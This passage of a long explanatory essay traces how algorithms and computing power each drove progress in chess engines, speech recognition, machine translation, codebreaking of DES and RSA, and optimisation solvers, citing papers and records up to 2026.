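To isolate the contribution of software in chess, Michael Hippke limited a modern program to the computing power of older machines in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 program with no neural network. At the speed of an ordinary 1997 PC, it had an estimated rating of about 3,000, above any human player. Hippke estimated that on a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994, it would have matched Kasparov.

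By this estimate, IBM would not have needed a supercomputer in 1997 if it had had modern chess software. Hippke put the advantage of the modern program at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or about ten years. When the world champion Vladimir Kramnik was preparing for a match against the program Fritz in 2001, he analysed the Deep Blue games with Fritz running on a laptop and was shocked to find that it seemed to play better than Deep Blue had.

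The ratings are approximate because Hippke derived them largely from games between programs, and such ratings don't correspond exactly to human ratings. Computation also helped produce the software. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes in thousands of games on volunteers' machines and keep those that win. Nobody could have run that many test games in 1994, so developers then would have had trouble discovering the program, even though their computers could have run it.

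### Stockfish's small network and Leela Chess Zero

In 2018, volunteers began rebuilding AlphaZero's chess program as an open project, Leela Chess Zero. It uses a large neural network on graphics chips and examines relatively few positions. At the time, its rival Stockfish relied on deep alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation function. From 2019 to mid-2020, the two programs took turns winning TCEC, the main computer chess championship.

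Stockfish's developers then replaced most of the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. They used NNUE, a design for ordinary processors that the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had introduced for shogi in 2018. All its layers are tiny except the first, which has about 41,000 inputs for each side, one for every combination of the king's square with another piece and its square. Only about 30 of these inputs are active at a time. An ordinary move switches one input off and another on, so the program subtracts one column of weights from a stored total and adds another instead of recomputing the whole layer.

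According to its developers, Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, typically won at least ten times as many game pairs against the previous version as it lost. Each pair consists of two games from the same opening, with the colours reversed. Stockfish has dominated the championship since. In early 2024, its developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether.

Breunig argues in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (August 2025) that this history counts against Sutton. He writes that Stockfish was still the top program, although its network was hundreds of times smaller than that of Leela's best version. Stockfish won by searching efficiently instead of using ever more compute, and it can run on a phone.

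Stockfish fits Sutton's argument better than Breunig allows, though he is right that the larger network lost. Stockfish's strength comes from search and learning, and its developers eventually deleted the hand-written chess knowledge. Its small network also benefits from large computations done elsewhere. The network first learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching, and later versions learned from games Leela's volunteers had generated on their graphics chips.

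Human insight mattered in the design of the network and the search. NNUE exploits how little each chess move changes the board, much as the hidden-surface algorithms of 1974 exploited the similarity between neighbouring lines of a picture. The championship results don't show which approach uses computation better in general, because Stockfish runs on many processor cores and Leela on graphics chips, and the organisers have to decide how much of each is fair.

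### Chess without search

A large enough network can play chess well without looking ahead. Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one with 270 million parameters in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They had Stockfish score every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion scores. The network learned to predict a move's score from the position alone, and during a game it played the move with the highest predicted score.

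The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only about 2,300. The researchers suggested that people may resign lost positions that a program would play on. The network was given only the current position, not the earlier moves, so it couldn't detect when a repetition would make the game a draw, and it sometimes failed to finish off a won game.

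Stockfish had done the search beforehand, to produce the training data. It spent 50 milliseconds on each score, so producing all 15 billion scores would take a single processor about 24 years.

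## Linguistic rules and large data in speech recognition and translation

A speech recogniser receives a noisy recording in which the same word sounds different every time, whereas a chess program receives an exact description of the board. There is also no complete list of the sentences people might say. Many early researchers therefore expected to need a lot of linguistics. The systems that replaced theirs learned from recordings and text, first by counting how often patterns occurred and later with neural networks.

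### Harpy and Hearsay-II

From 1971 to 1976, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid several groups to build programs to understand spoken sentences. The programs had to handle connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and correctly interpret more than 90% of sentences.

Carnegie Mellon University built two of the programs. The first, Hearsay-II, divided many kinds of expertise among independent modules. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes modules that found syllables, proposed words, applied grammar or checked a predicted word against the sound. The modules stored their guesses, with ratings, in a shared database called the blackboard, which could hold both "tell Bob rings" and "till Bob brings" until a module found evidence against one of them. A scheduler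 gave computing time to the most promising guesses first.

The second program, Harpy, did most of its linguistic work before anyone spoke:

1. **Word network.** A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
2. **Sound network.** The compiler replaced each word with a small network of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet.
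3. **Matching.** To recognise a sentence, Harpy cut the recording into short segments and compared them with the network from left to right, adding up a score for each path.
4. **Pruning.** After each segment, it dropped every path whose score had fallen too far behind the best one. This is called beam search.

Harpy's network for a 1,011-word task had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Harpy typically compared only about 3% of the nodes with the recording. It kept more paths where the speech was unclear and fewer where one path matched much better than the others.

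The table gives the results from the end of the programme in 1976, including those of two systems from other organisations. The second column shows the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point in a sentence.

| System | Possible next words | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
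| SDC | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 196 | 56% | 500 |

Only the two Carnegie Mellon systems are directly comparable, because the others worked on different tasks with looser grammars. Even that comparison is rough, since Hearsay-II was tested on 22 sentences and its 9% error rate means two mistakes.

Erman and colleagues, who had worked on the losing system, Hearsay-II, gave three likely reasons for Harpy's lead. Harpy needed little computation to examine each path, so it could keep doubtful ones for longer, while Hearsay-II was more likely to discard the right answer early. Harpy also had better rules for word boundaries. And because its test runs took less computation, its developers had debugged and tuned it far more.

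Sutton describes this contest as a win for statistical methods that "did much more computation" and were based on hidden Markov models (explained below). The published figures don't support that description well. Harpy used about a third as much computation as Hearsay-II per second of speech, and people wrote its grammar, pronunciations and boundary rules. It did take its search style from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program that used a hidden Markov model. Harpy's victory shows the value of a simple, uniform search, but it is little evidence about learning from data.

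Erman and colleagues doubted that Harpy's design would extend to richer language, because the network grew very large as the grammar became more complex. They also noted that memory and processing kept getting cheaper, which might solve this problem.

### Hidden Markov models

IBM worked on speech recognition outside the DARPA programme. According to Erman and colleagues, it aimed to rely very little on the tight grammars and narrow tasks that the DARPA systems used. Without those restrictions, a recogniser has to choose among far more possible sentences, so it needs a good way to judge which are likely.

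IBM's group, led by Frederick Jelinek, treated this as a problem of probability. Given a recording A, the recogniser looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

P(W) × P(A | W)

P(W) is the probability that somebody would say those words, and the language model is the part of the program that estimates it. P(A | W) is the probability that saying those words would produce this recording. Suppose "till" fits the sound slightly better than "tell", with P(A | W) at 0.003 for "till" and 0.002 for "tell". But "tell" is ten times as likely before "Bob", with P(W) at 0.01 for "tell" and 0.001 for "till". The products are 0.000003 for "till" and 0.00002 for "tell", so the recogniser chooses "tell".

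A hidden Markov model supplies the second factor. It represents a word as a chain of states, roughly one or a few for each speech sound. The program divides the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second. At each slice, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next. Each state has its own probabilities for the kinds of sound it produces. When someone speaks slowly, the model stays in each state for more slices. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the sounds, so the program has to infer which state produced each slice.

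The model needs many of these probabilities. A phonetician can say that the "t" in "butter" often sounds like a "d", but can't say how often, for which speakers, or how much the sound varies. The program can estimate all of this from recordings with transcripts. It starts with rough values, uses them to work out which slices probably belong to which state, recalculates the values from that assignment, and repeats until the values settle. If the estimates are poor, developers usually add more recordings and don't have to rewrite any rules.

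People still supplied the basic structure, including the list of speech sounds and a dictionary of pronunciations. According to *A brief history of speech recognition*, a summary by the speech company Soniox, James Baker had introduced the approach at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s, and Bell Labs also developed systems of this type. In 1988, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx recognised connected speech from people it had not been trained on, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

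### A thousand times more text

By 2001 statistical methods were common in language research, but most researchers still trained and compared them on a million words or less. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) tested the effect of using far more. Their task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label training data for this task by hand, because a program can hide the word in an edited text and treat the writer's choice as the correct answer.

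"Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation" (Banko and Brill, 2001) compared four fairly simple learning algorithms on choosing between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Two adjusted the weights they gave to surrounding words after each mistake, one counted how often each surrounding word appeared with each answer, and one looked up similar examples in memory. All four kept improving as the training text grew from one million to one billion words, and none had levelled off by then. The gain from more text was larger than the differences between the algorithms.

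The ranking of learners on a million words was therefore a weak guide to which one to use on a billion, and a small lead on a million words helped less than having more text. Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, had already found something similar for language models. Of the factors they varied, the amount of training data most affected how the methods compared.

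The result depends on having data that already contains the correct answers. Translation systems need texts paired with their translations, which are much scarcer than ordinary text. But as in speech recognition, part of the system can learn from text in one language alone.

### Translation by counting

A statistical translator from French to English looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e), where f is the French sentence. The translation model supplies P(f | e) and needs parallel text, such as United Nations proceedings. An early IBM version stored, for example, the probabilities that "hello" becomes "bonjour", that one English word becomes two French words, and that the fifth English word ends up third in the French sentence. A language model again supplies P(e). It can learn from any English text, and the web provided an enormous amount of it.

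At a 2005 workshop, Franz Och of Google presented as his main slide a bar chart in which translation quality rose steadily with the size of the language model's training text, up to more than a trillion words (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023, *First Tragedy, then Parse*). Researchers in the audience feared that years of their work had become irrelevant. Google published its method in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007), which describes training on up to two trillion tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks).

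These were n-gram models. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and the model predicts each word from the n − 1 before it. With n = 3, the estimated probability of "car" after "the red" is the number of times "the red car" occurs in the training text divided by the number of times "the red" occurs. If those counts are 50 and 1,000, the estimate is 0.05.

If a phrase such as "the red wheelbarrow" never occurs in the training text, its estimated probability is zero, and the translator will never produce it. Smoothing methods deal with this by moving some probability from phrases that occur in the text to phrases that don't.

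Kneser–Ney smoothing, the most accurate of the standard methods, subtracts a fixed amount from every count and redistributes the freed probability according to how many different words each word follows. "Francisco" may be common in a text, but it nearly always follows "San", so the method gives it a low probability after any other word. "Wheelbarrow" is rarer but follows many different words, so it gets a larger share than it would based on frequency alone. The probabilities of all possible next words still add up to 1.

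Google's alternative was much simpler:

- If the phrase occurs in the training text, use its raw frequency, as in the "red car" example.
- If it doesn't, drop the first word, look up the shorter phrase, and multiply its score by 0.4.

Suppose "wheelbarrow" never follows "the red" but follows "red" in 2 cases out of 10,000. Its score after "the red" is 0.4 × 0.0002 = 0.00008. If "wheelbarrow" never followed "red" either, the score would be 0.4 × 0.4 times the overall frequency of "wheelbarrow".

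These scores aren't proper probabilities. The raw frequencies of the words seen after "the red" already add up to 1, so any score for an unseen word pushes the total above 1. The Google team named the method Stupid Backoff because they first thought something so simple couldn't work. Its advantage was that it needed only raw counts, which a large cluster of computers could easily collect in parallel. The final model held up to 300 billion n-grams.

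Brants and colleagues found that Stupid Backoff approached the quality of Kneser–Ney smoothing as the training data grew, though they did not claim in their summary that it surpassed Kneser–Ney on the same data. Its advantage was that a team with a fixed budget could train it on much more text, and the extra text helped more than careful smoothing did.

Translation improved steadily with more text, but the amount needed grew quickly. Researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with one made by a person. Saphra and colleagues note that BLEU rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each equal gain in the score required doubling the text. Going from one billion to two trillion words takes 11 doublings, and another 11 would bring the total to about 4,000 trillion words.

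### How careful smoothing returned

Stupid Backoff lost its main advantage within a few years. A free program called KenLM greatly reduced the time and memory needed for Kneser–Ney smoothing by organising the calculation better. In 2013, it built a full model from 126 billion tokens in 2.8 days on one machine with 140 gigabytes of memory. On a smaller collection, it used 14% of the time and 8% of the memory that a standard older program needed. A year later, researchers used Kneser–Ney smoothing on 975 billion tokens from the web.

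Saphra and colleagues credit KenLM with ending large companies' dominance in translation into English. In 2013, an academic group with modest hardware clearly won that part of the field's annual competition. Cheaper computers and better software both contributed. Crude counting had won because the careful method required too much computation at that scale, and a better algorithm could remove that obstacle. In film rendering, by contrast, making the approximations faster could not fix their errors.

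Grammatical rules did not return in the same way. Many researchers improved translation by adding information about sentence structure, especially when they had little training data, and Google tested the promising ideas on its own much larger datasets. Google's statistical system was still a table of phrases and their translations when the company retired it. Saphra and colleagues conclude that this research led to no lasting inventions based on syntax or meaning, because larger datasets already supplied much of what sentence structure had added.

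### What counting could not learn

Adding more text can't fill a table with every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences. A text of two trillion words contains at most two trillion of these sequences, or one in five trillion. Most of the others are nonsense, but many are ordinary sentences that nobody has written. Five-word sequences also miss connections between words farther apart in a sentence, and using longer sequences makes the shortage of examples worse.

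In 2024, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues tested how well counting could predict text with modern storage. Their system, Infini-gram, indexed five trillion tokens and had no fixed limit on phrase length. To predict the next token, it found the longest phrase immediately before it that also occurred in the collection, then counted which tokens followed that phrase. It predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time in human-written text.

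That is a good result for a lookup table, but a long phrase may occur only once in the whole collection. Counting then gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed it and zero to every alternative. The researchers got better predictions by combining the counts with a neural network's predictions, so the counts held useful information but were not a replacement for the network.

A neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and learns similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts. In an invented example, "cat" has the vector (0.9, 0.1), "dog" (0.8, 0.2) and "train" (0.1, 0.9). To score "slept" as the next word, the model multiplies the matching numbers in the vectors for "slept" and the previous word, then adds the results. When trained on "the cat slept", it adds half of the vector for "cat" to the vector for "slept". This raises the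 score for "slept" by 0.41 after "cat", 0.37 after "dog" and only 0.09 after "train".

Training on a sentence about a cat therefore also changes the network's predictions about dogs, whereas in a table of counts it would change only the entries for the phrases in that sentence. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers to represent each word and also represent whole contexts as numbers, so they can estimate how likely an unseen phrase is from its similarity to others.

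Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a neural language model of this kind in 2003, but such models were too slow to train on large collections of text until graphics chips sped up training years later. In 2014, researchers began building translation systems that consisted of a single neural network, and Google began replacing its phrase tables in 2016. Most later systems use the Transformer design. Saphra and colleagues write that neural translation abruptly ended a decade of growth in the statistical approach.

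### A crossover in data

Neural translation was not better at every size. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained both kinds of system on English and Spanish text and compared their BLEU scores:

| Words of parallel text | Phrase-based system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

With the smallest collection, the neural system produced almost nothing useful. It overtook the phrase-based system somewhere below 24 million words and kept improving faster. A much larger language model raised the phrase-based system's best score to 30.4, still slightly below the neural system's.

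The crossover point depended on skill as well as data. In 2019, Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that neural systems could beat phrase-based ones with far less text if researchers chose settings suited to small collections, such as smaller vocabularies. A better sampler had similarly moved the crossover in rendering. N-gram models remained competitive in some low-data tests around that time, especially for languages in which each word has many forms.

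Speech recognition adopted neural networks in stages. Researchers first kept the hidden Markov model and used a neural network to score how well each slice of sound matched each of its states. In 2011, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported that this cut the share of wrong words in telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Later systems learned to convert sound directly to text, without a pronunciation dictionary. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours (about 78 years) of transcribed recordings.

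Sutton's argument fits this longer history much better than it fits the 1976 contest. Each stage used more computation and data, and fewer rules about language. But the move from counts to vectors was a new idea, and it was still needed even with Google's two trillion tokens.

### Languages with little data

For widely spoken languages, evaluators now have trouble finding texts hard enough to test translation systems. The organisers of WMT, the main annual translation evaluation, chose difficult passages for the 2025 round because the best systems did too well on ordinary ones. General-purpose language models took many of the top places.

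For most languages, more computing power helps little because there is too little text to train on. In 2023, Saphra and colleagues wrote that machine translation was still impossible for the vast majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Progress has often come from people who collected material, such as translations of the Bible, debates from the Nunavut parliament in Canada, and a Haitian Creole collection that researchers assembled quickly after the 2010 earthquake.

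In November 2025, Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a family of speech recognition models covering more than 1,600 languages. In Meta's own tests, the models got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of those languages. However, a character error rate near 10% can still leave a mistake in many words, and test recordings are often clearer than everyday speech. The models first learn from a large amount of untranscribed speech, and what they learn from some languages helps with others, so a new language needs fewer transcribed recordings.

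Even when a language has little written text, translated examples can help a language model more than grammatical explanations. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, but a linguist has written a grammar of it. Researchers found that a large language model translated Kalamang noticeably better with this book in its input. In work first published in 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated example sentences from its grammatical explanations and found that nearly all of the improvement came from the examples, while the explanations added very little.

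The explanations were more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as labelling the parts of a word. For translation, the linguist's most valuable contribution was a small set of reliable examples, which existed only because someone had learned the language and written them down. This finding covers only a few languages and the models of that time, and a later model might make better use of a written rule.

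## Key search and mathematical shortcuts in codebreaking

A decryption key is either right or wrong, whereas a rough translation can still be useful. With a single wrong bit in the key, a good cipher produces gibberish, so a codebreaker can't start from an easily found approximation and improve it. Codebreakers therefore compare methods only by the resources needed to find the key. Trying every key was more practical against the Data Encryption Standard cipher than the clever attacks mathematicians had found. Brute force was never practical against the RSA cipher, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

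### Shortcuts against the Data Encryption Standard

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the US government adopted it in 1977. The cipher scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits (eight characters), using 16 rounds of mixing that depend on a secret key. The key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ (about 7.2 × 10¹⁶) possible keys.

Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Certain differences then appear in the encrypted output more often than they would by chance, and this pattern reveals parts of the key. Against the full Data Encryption Standard (DES), the attack needs about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages.

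Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, from 1993, needs about 2⁴³ messages to break DES, and the attacker only has to know them, not choose them. The attack adds up certain bits of the message, the scrambled text and the key. In a perfect cipher, the total would be even exactly half the time. In DES, it is even slightly more or less than half the time. The square-root rule from Monte Carlo methods applies here too, so detecting a bias of one in three million takes roughly three million squared, or 9 × 10¹², messages, which is about 2⁴³.

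Both numbers are far below 2⁵⁶, but they count messages encrypted with the same key, and an attacker has to get those messages from somebody else. At eight bytes each, 2⁴³ messages fill 70 terabytes. A 1.5-megabit line, a good business connection in the 1990s, would have taken about 12 years to carry them, and about 190 years to carry the 2⁴⁷ messages of the differential attack. Matsui recovered a DES key in 1994, in 50 days on 12 workstations, but he could encrypt all the messages himself.

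The differential attack was weak partly because IBM's designers had discovered the technique by 1974 and built the cipher to resist it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, disclosed this in 1994.

### Trying every key

Key search needs almost no data. A wrong key has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of decrypting a 64-bit block to the right text, so a single known block is nearly always enough to identify the right key among 2⁵⁶.

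Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a key-search machine in 1977 and estimated that it would cost $20 million. Diffie (1998) lists several later designs in his foreword to *Cracking DES*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a much cheaper machine to prove that the DES key was too short. EFF reported that it took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998, the machine won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second.

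At 90 billion keys a second, trying all 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys takes about 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. The right key is equally likely to be anywhere in the search order, so the average search takes half as long. EFF was somewhat lucky that its machine found the key in 56 hours, after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. Earlier contests had used many ordinary computers connected over the internet. According to CBS News' *Secret Code Quickly Cracked*, one of those searches took five months and another took 39 days.

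Key search is perfectly parallelisable. According to O'Reilly, the publisher of *Cracking DES*, each custom chip held 24 identical search units, and each unit tested 2.5 million keys a second. Rambus, which later bought one of the firms that designed the machine, says more than 37,000 of these units were running when the machine found the key. Multiplying the two figures gives 92.5 billion keys a second. Dividing the work loses essentially nothing, because each unit gets its own range of keys and contacts the controlling PC only when a decryption looks plausible. The PC then applies a stricter test. Unlike Deep Blue's chess chips, which often had to wait for each other's results, the search units never wait for one another, so doubling the number of chips halves the search time.

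Adding different kinds of machine is just as easy. In January 1999, EFF's purpose-built machine and nearly 100,000 PCs found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, together testing 245 billion keys a second, according to EFF (1999). That works out to about 1.5 million keys a second for each PC, which is slower than a single one of the 37,000 units in EFF's machine.

### Why a longer key defeats key search

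Brute force broke DES because its keys were only 56 bits long. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, which cancels about two years of hardware progress but adds almost no work for the person encrypting the message. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES in 2001, has keys of at least 128 bits, so it has at least 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, times as many possible keys as DES.

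At the speed of EFF's machine, trying all 128-bit keys would take about 10²⁰ years. A billion of these machines would still need more than 100 billion years. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, it would be 144 years before a machine of the same price could do the search in nine days.

### How sieving avoids trial division

An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds them can work out the private key. In 1977, the cipher's inventors published a 129-digit product, now known as RSA-129, as a challenge. The brute-force method is trial division, which tries 2, 3, 5 and so on until one divides the number exactly. The smaller prime can be as large as the number's square root, so this could take about 10⁶⁴ steps. At 90 billion steps a second, that is more than 10⁴⁵ years.

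Sieving methods look instead for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. A small example is 1,649:

1. **Choose some small primes.** Here 2 and 5 are enough.
2. **Collect relations.** The program squares numbers just above the square root of 1,649 and subtracts 1,649. It keeps the results that break down completely into the chosen primes. 41² − 1,649 = 32 = 2⁵ qualifies, and so does 43² − 1,649 = 200 = 2³ × 5². But 42² − 1,649 = 115 = 5 × 23, so the program throws it away.
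3. **Combine relations into a square.** In 32 × 200 = 2⁸ × 5², every prime appears an even number of times, so the product is a square, 80².
4. **Extract the factor.** 41 × 43 = 1,763, and 1,763² − 80² is a multiple of 1,649. It is also equal to (1,763 − 80) × (1,763 + 80), or 1,683 × 1,843. The largest number that divides both 1,683 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

Finding a common divisor is quick even for enormous numbers. When a combination yields only the factors 1 and the number itself, the program tries another.

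The name "sieve" comes from how the program does step 2. Multiples of 5 occur at regular intervals in the list of results, so the program can jump straight to them without testing each result. For large numbers, the program needs millions or billions of relations. It then chooses which ones to combine by solving a huge system of equations in zeros and ones. This is called the matrix step. Sieving can be divided among machines almost as well as key search can, but in the matrix step the machines must exchange data constantly.

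The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance introduced in 1981, works much like this example. The number field sieve, which followed around 1990, uses more advanced algebra to reduce the size of the numbers it has to break down. Smaller numbers are far more likely to have only small prime factors, so the program wastes less computation.

### The growth formula

Cook (2019), in *New RSA factoring challenge solved*, uses the standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve to judge the safety of longer keys. The time is proportional to

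exp( (c + o(1)) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

- N is the number to factor.
- exp(x) means e to the power x, with e ≈ 2.718.
- ln is the natural logarithm. ln N is about 2.3 times the number of digits in N, and ln ln N is the logarithm of that logarithm, which grows very slowly.
- c is the constant (64/9)^(1/3), about 1.92.
- o(1) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Nobody knows its exact value for a given N.

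For trial division, the corresponding formula is exp(½ ln N), which equals the square root of N. Its exponent grows in proportion to the number of digits in N, while the exponent for the number field sieve grows only a little faster than the cube root of the number of digits.

| Digits in N | Trial division | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 10⁶⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |
| 250 | 10¹²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
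| 617 | 10³⁰⁸ | 10⁴⁴ | 10³⁵ |

These figures leave out the o(1) term, so they indicate how the work grows rather than the actual number of operations. By these figures, the two sieves need about the same work at 129 digits, which is close to the size at which the number field sieve overtook the quadratic sieve in practice. In 1996, researchers used the number field sieve to factor a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computer time that RSA-129 had taken with the quadratic sieve.

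### Factoring records from 1994 to 2026

| Year | Number | Digits | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | RSA-129 | 129 | About 1,600 volunteers' machines over six months, then a supercomputer |
| 1999 | RSA-155 | 155 | Many machines over about seven months, including nine days on a supercomputer |
| 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | Almost 2,000 core-years |
| 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 | 900 core-years |
| 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | 2,700 core-years |
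| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | 4,900 GPU-days |
| September 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | Up to 2,048 GPUs |

A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. Some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits. Every record after RSA-129 used the number field sieve.

By the growth formula, RSA-240 is about twice as hard to factor as RSA-768, yet it took less than half the core-years. *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019) reproduces the team's breakdown of 800 core-years for sieving and 100 for the matrix. In *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*, the team credited algorithmic advances for using much less computing power than earlier records or Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) had suggested. Part of the drop probably came from newer processors doing more work per core-year. RSA-250 followed within months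 using the same software, and *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) notes that it took tens of thousands of machines.

Hardware made a bigger difference in 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, moved both the sieving and the matrix step for RSA-260 to graphics chips. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the equivalent cost at about $414,000 and the time at about two weeks. Sieving took 3,813 of the 4,900 GPU-days and produced 8.3 billion distinct relations. The matrix had 656 million rows. Lu used the known algorithm, and AI coding agents helped him adapt and tune open-source software to run it. He estimated that his sieving was about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice.

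Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250. That would be about 8,100 core-years on the 2020 team's processors, compared with 13 GPU-years for Lu. A graphics chip is much bigger than one processor core, though, and Lu's gain came from both faster chips and better code. Sixteen days later, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with help from the company's AI model Claude. The figure of 2,048 GPUs comes from Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), a weak source for a technical detail.

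Programmers have also moved the older algorithm, the quadratic sieve, to graphics chips. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs entirely on them, and its developers scaled it from a single chip to a data centre with 1,081,344 small processing cores. Faster chips don't change how the work grows with the length of the number being factored, though. By the growth formulas, going from 155 to 260 digits multiplies the quadratic sieve's work by about ten million and the number field sieve's by only about 90,000.

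### What a faster machine buys

How much extra hardware helps depends on how fast the work grows with the length of the key or number. A machine a thousand times faster lets a key search cover keys 10 bits longer and lets trial division factor numbers 6 digits longer. The number field sieve, starting from 250 digits, can factor numbers about 75 digits longer. A better algorithm therefore also increases the gain from later hardware improvements.

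Even so, the sieve is far from being able to factor the keys in common use, which have 617 digits (2,048 bits). Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that factoring such a key would take about 10¹⁰ times as much effort as RSA-260. A million of Lu's graphics chips would need more than 100,000 years to do it.

Mathematical shortcuts can also break ciphers and related schemes that don't rely on factoring. In March 2004, volunteers began a brute-force search for two messages with the same MD5 fingerprint, a 128-bit code that software used to check files. They expected to need about 2⁶⁴ attempts. Before they finished, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a mathematical way to construct such pairs, and the volunteers stopped that August. DES resisted shortcuts better because its designers had left attackers less structure to exploit.

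### New shortcuts in 2026

A clever attack can also substitute data for computing, as linear cryptanalysis did. In autumn 2026, researchers in San Diego and Nancy showed how to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the attack took 1,380 core-years for a 1,024-bit key, whereas factoring the key would take 500,000 to 1,000,000. For 2,048-bit keys, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack reduces the work from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰, which is still out of reach.

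The attacker first has to get the key's owner to process an enormous number of chosen values without the usual padding (extra data that signing software adds to a message). Most RSA signature systems never process unpadded values. One exception is Privacy Pass, which lets people prove to a website that they are legitimate users without revealing who they are. An attack on it would need about 2⁴³ tokens.

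AI systems have also begun to find such improvements. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that in November, agents from Google DeepMind cut the average cost of factoring each additional 1,024-bit key in a batch by a factor of 30.

Later that month, rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a factoring method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned the rumour on his blog, but then struck out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. It also mentions new factoring results from Google Research, which concern algorithms slower than polynomial time and don't break RSA. According to 路老闆's *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (2026), nobody had announced a break of 2,048-bit RSA as of 5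 December. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some current encryption, but it did not name the systems.

In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time method for quantum computers, but nobody has built a quantum computer large and stable enough to use it on real keys. Researchers' estimates of the size needed for a 2,048-bit key fell from 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2019 to under a million in 2025. A February 2026 preprint estimated fewer than 100,000, under particular assumptions about speed and error rates.

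Aaronson expects elliptic-curve encryption, a newer alternative to RSA, to fall to quantum computers slightly sooner than RSA does (*On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*). Ordinary computers have no shortcut against it as good as the number field sieve is against RSA, so its users chose keys of only 256 bits. Shorter keys make Shor's method easier to run.

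## Algorithms and hardware in optimisation solvers

Optimisation solvers are programs that look for the best plan within given limits. Airlines use them to assign aircraft to flights, and power companies use them to choose which generators to run. Companies have sold solvers in numbered versions since the 1980s, so researchers can run an old version and a new one on the same computer and attribute the difference in speed to software. In most of these comparisons, better algorithms contributed about as much as faster machines, or more. Since 2021, a simpler method that suits graphics chips has begun to compete with the solvers in these comparisons.

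### How linear programming works

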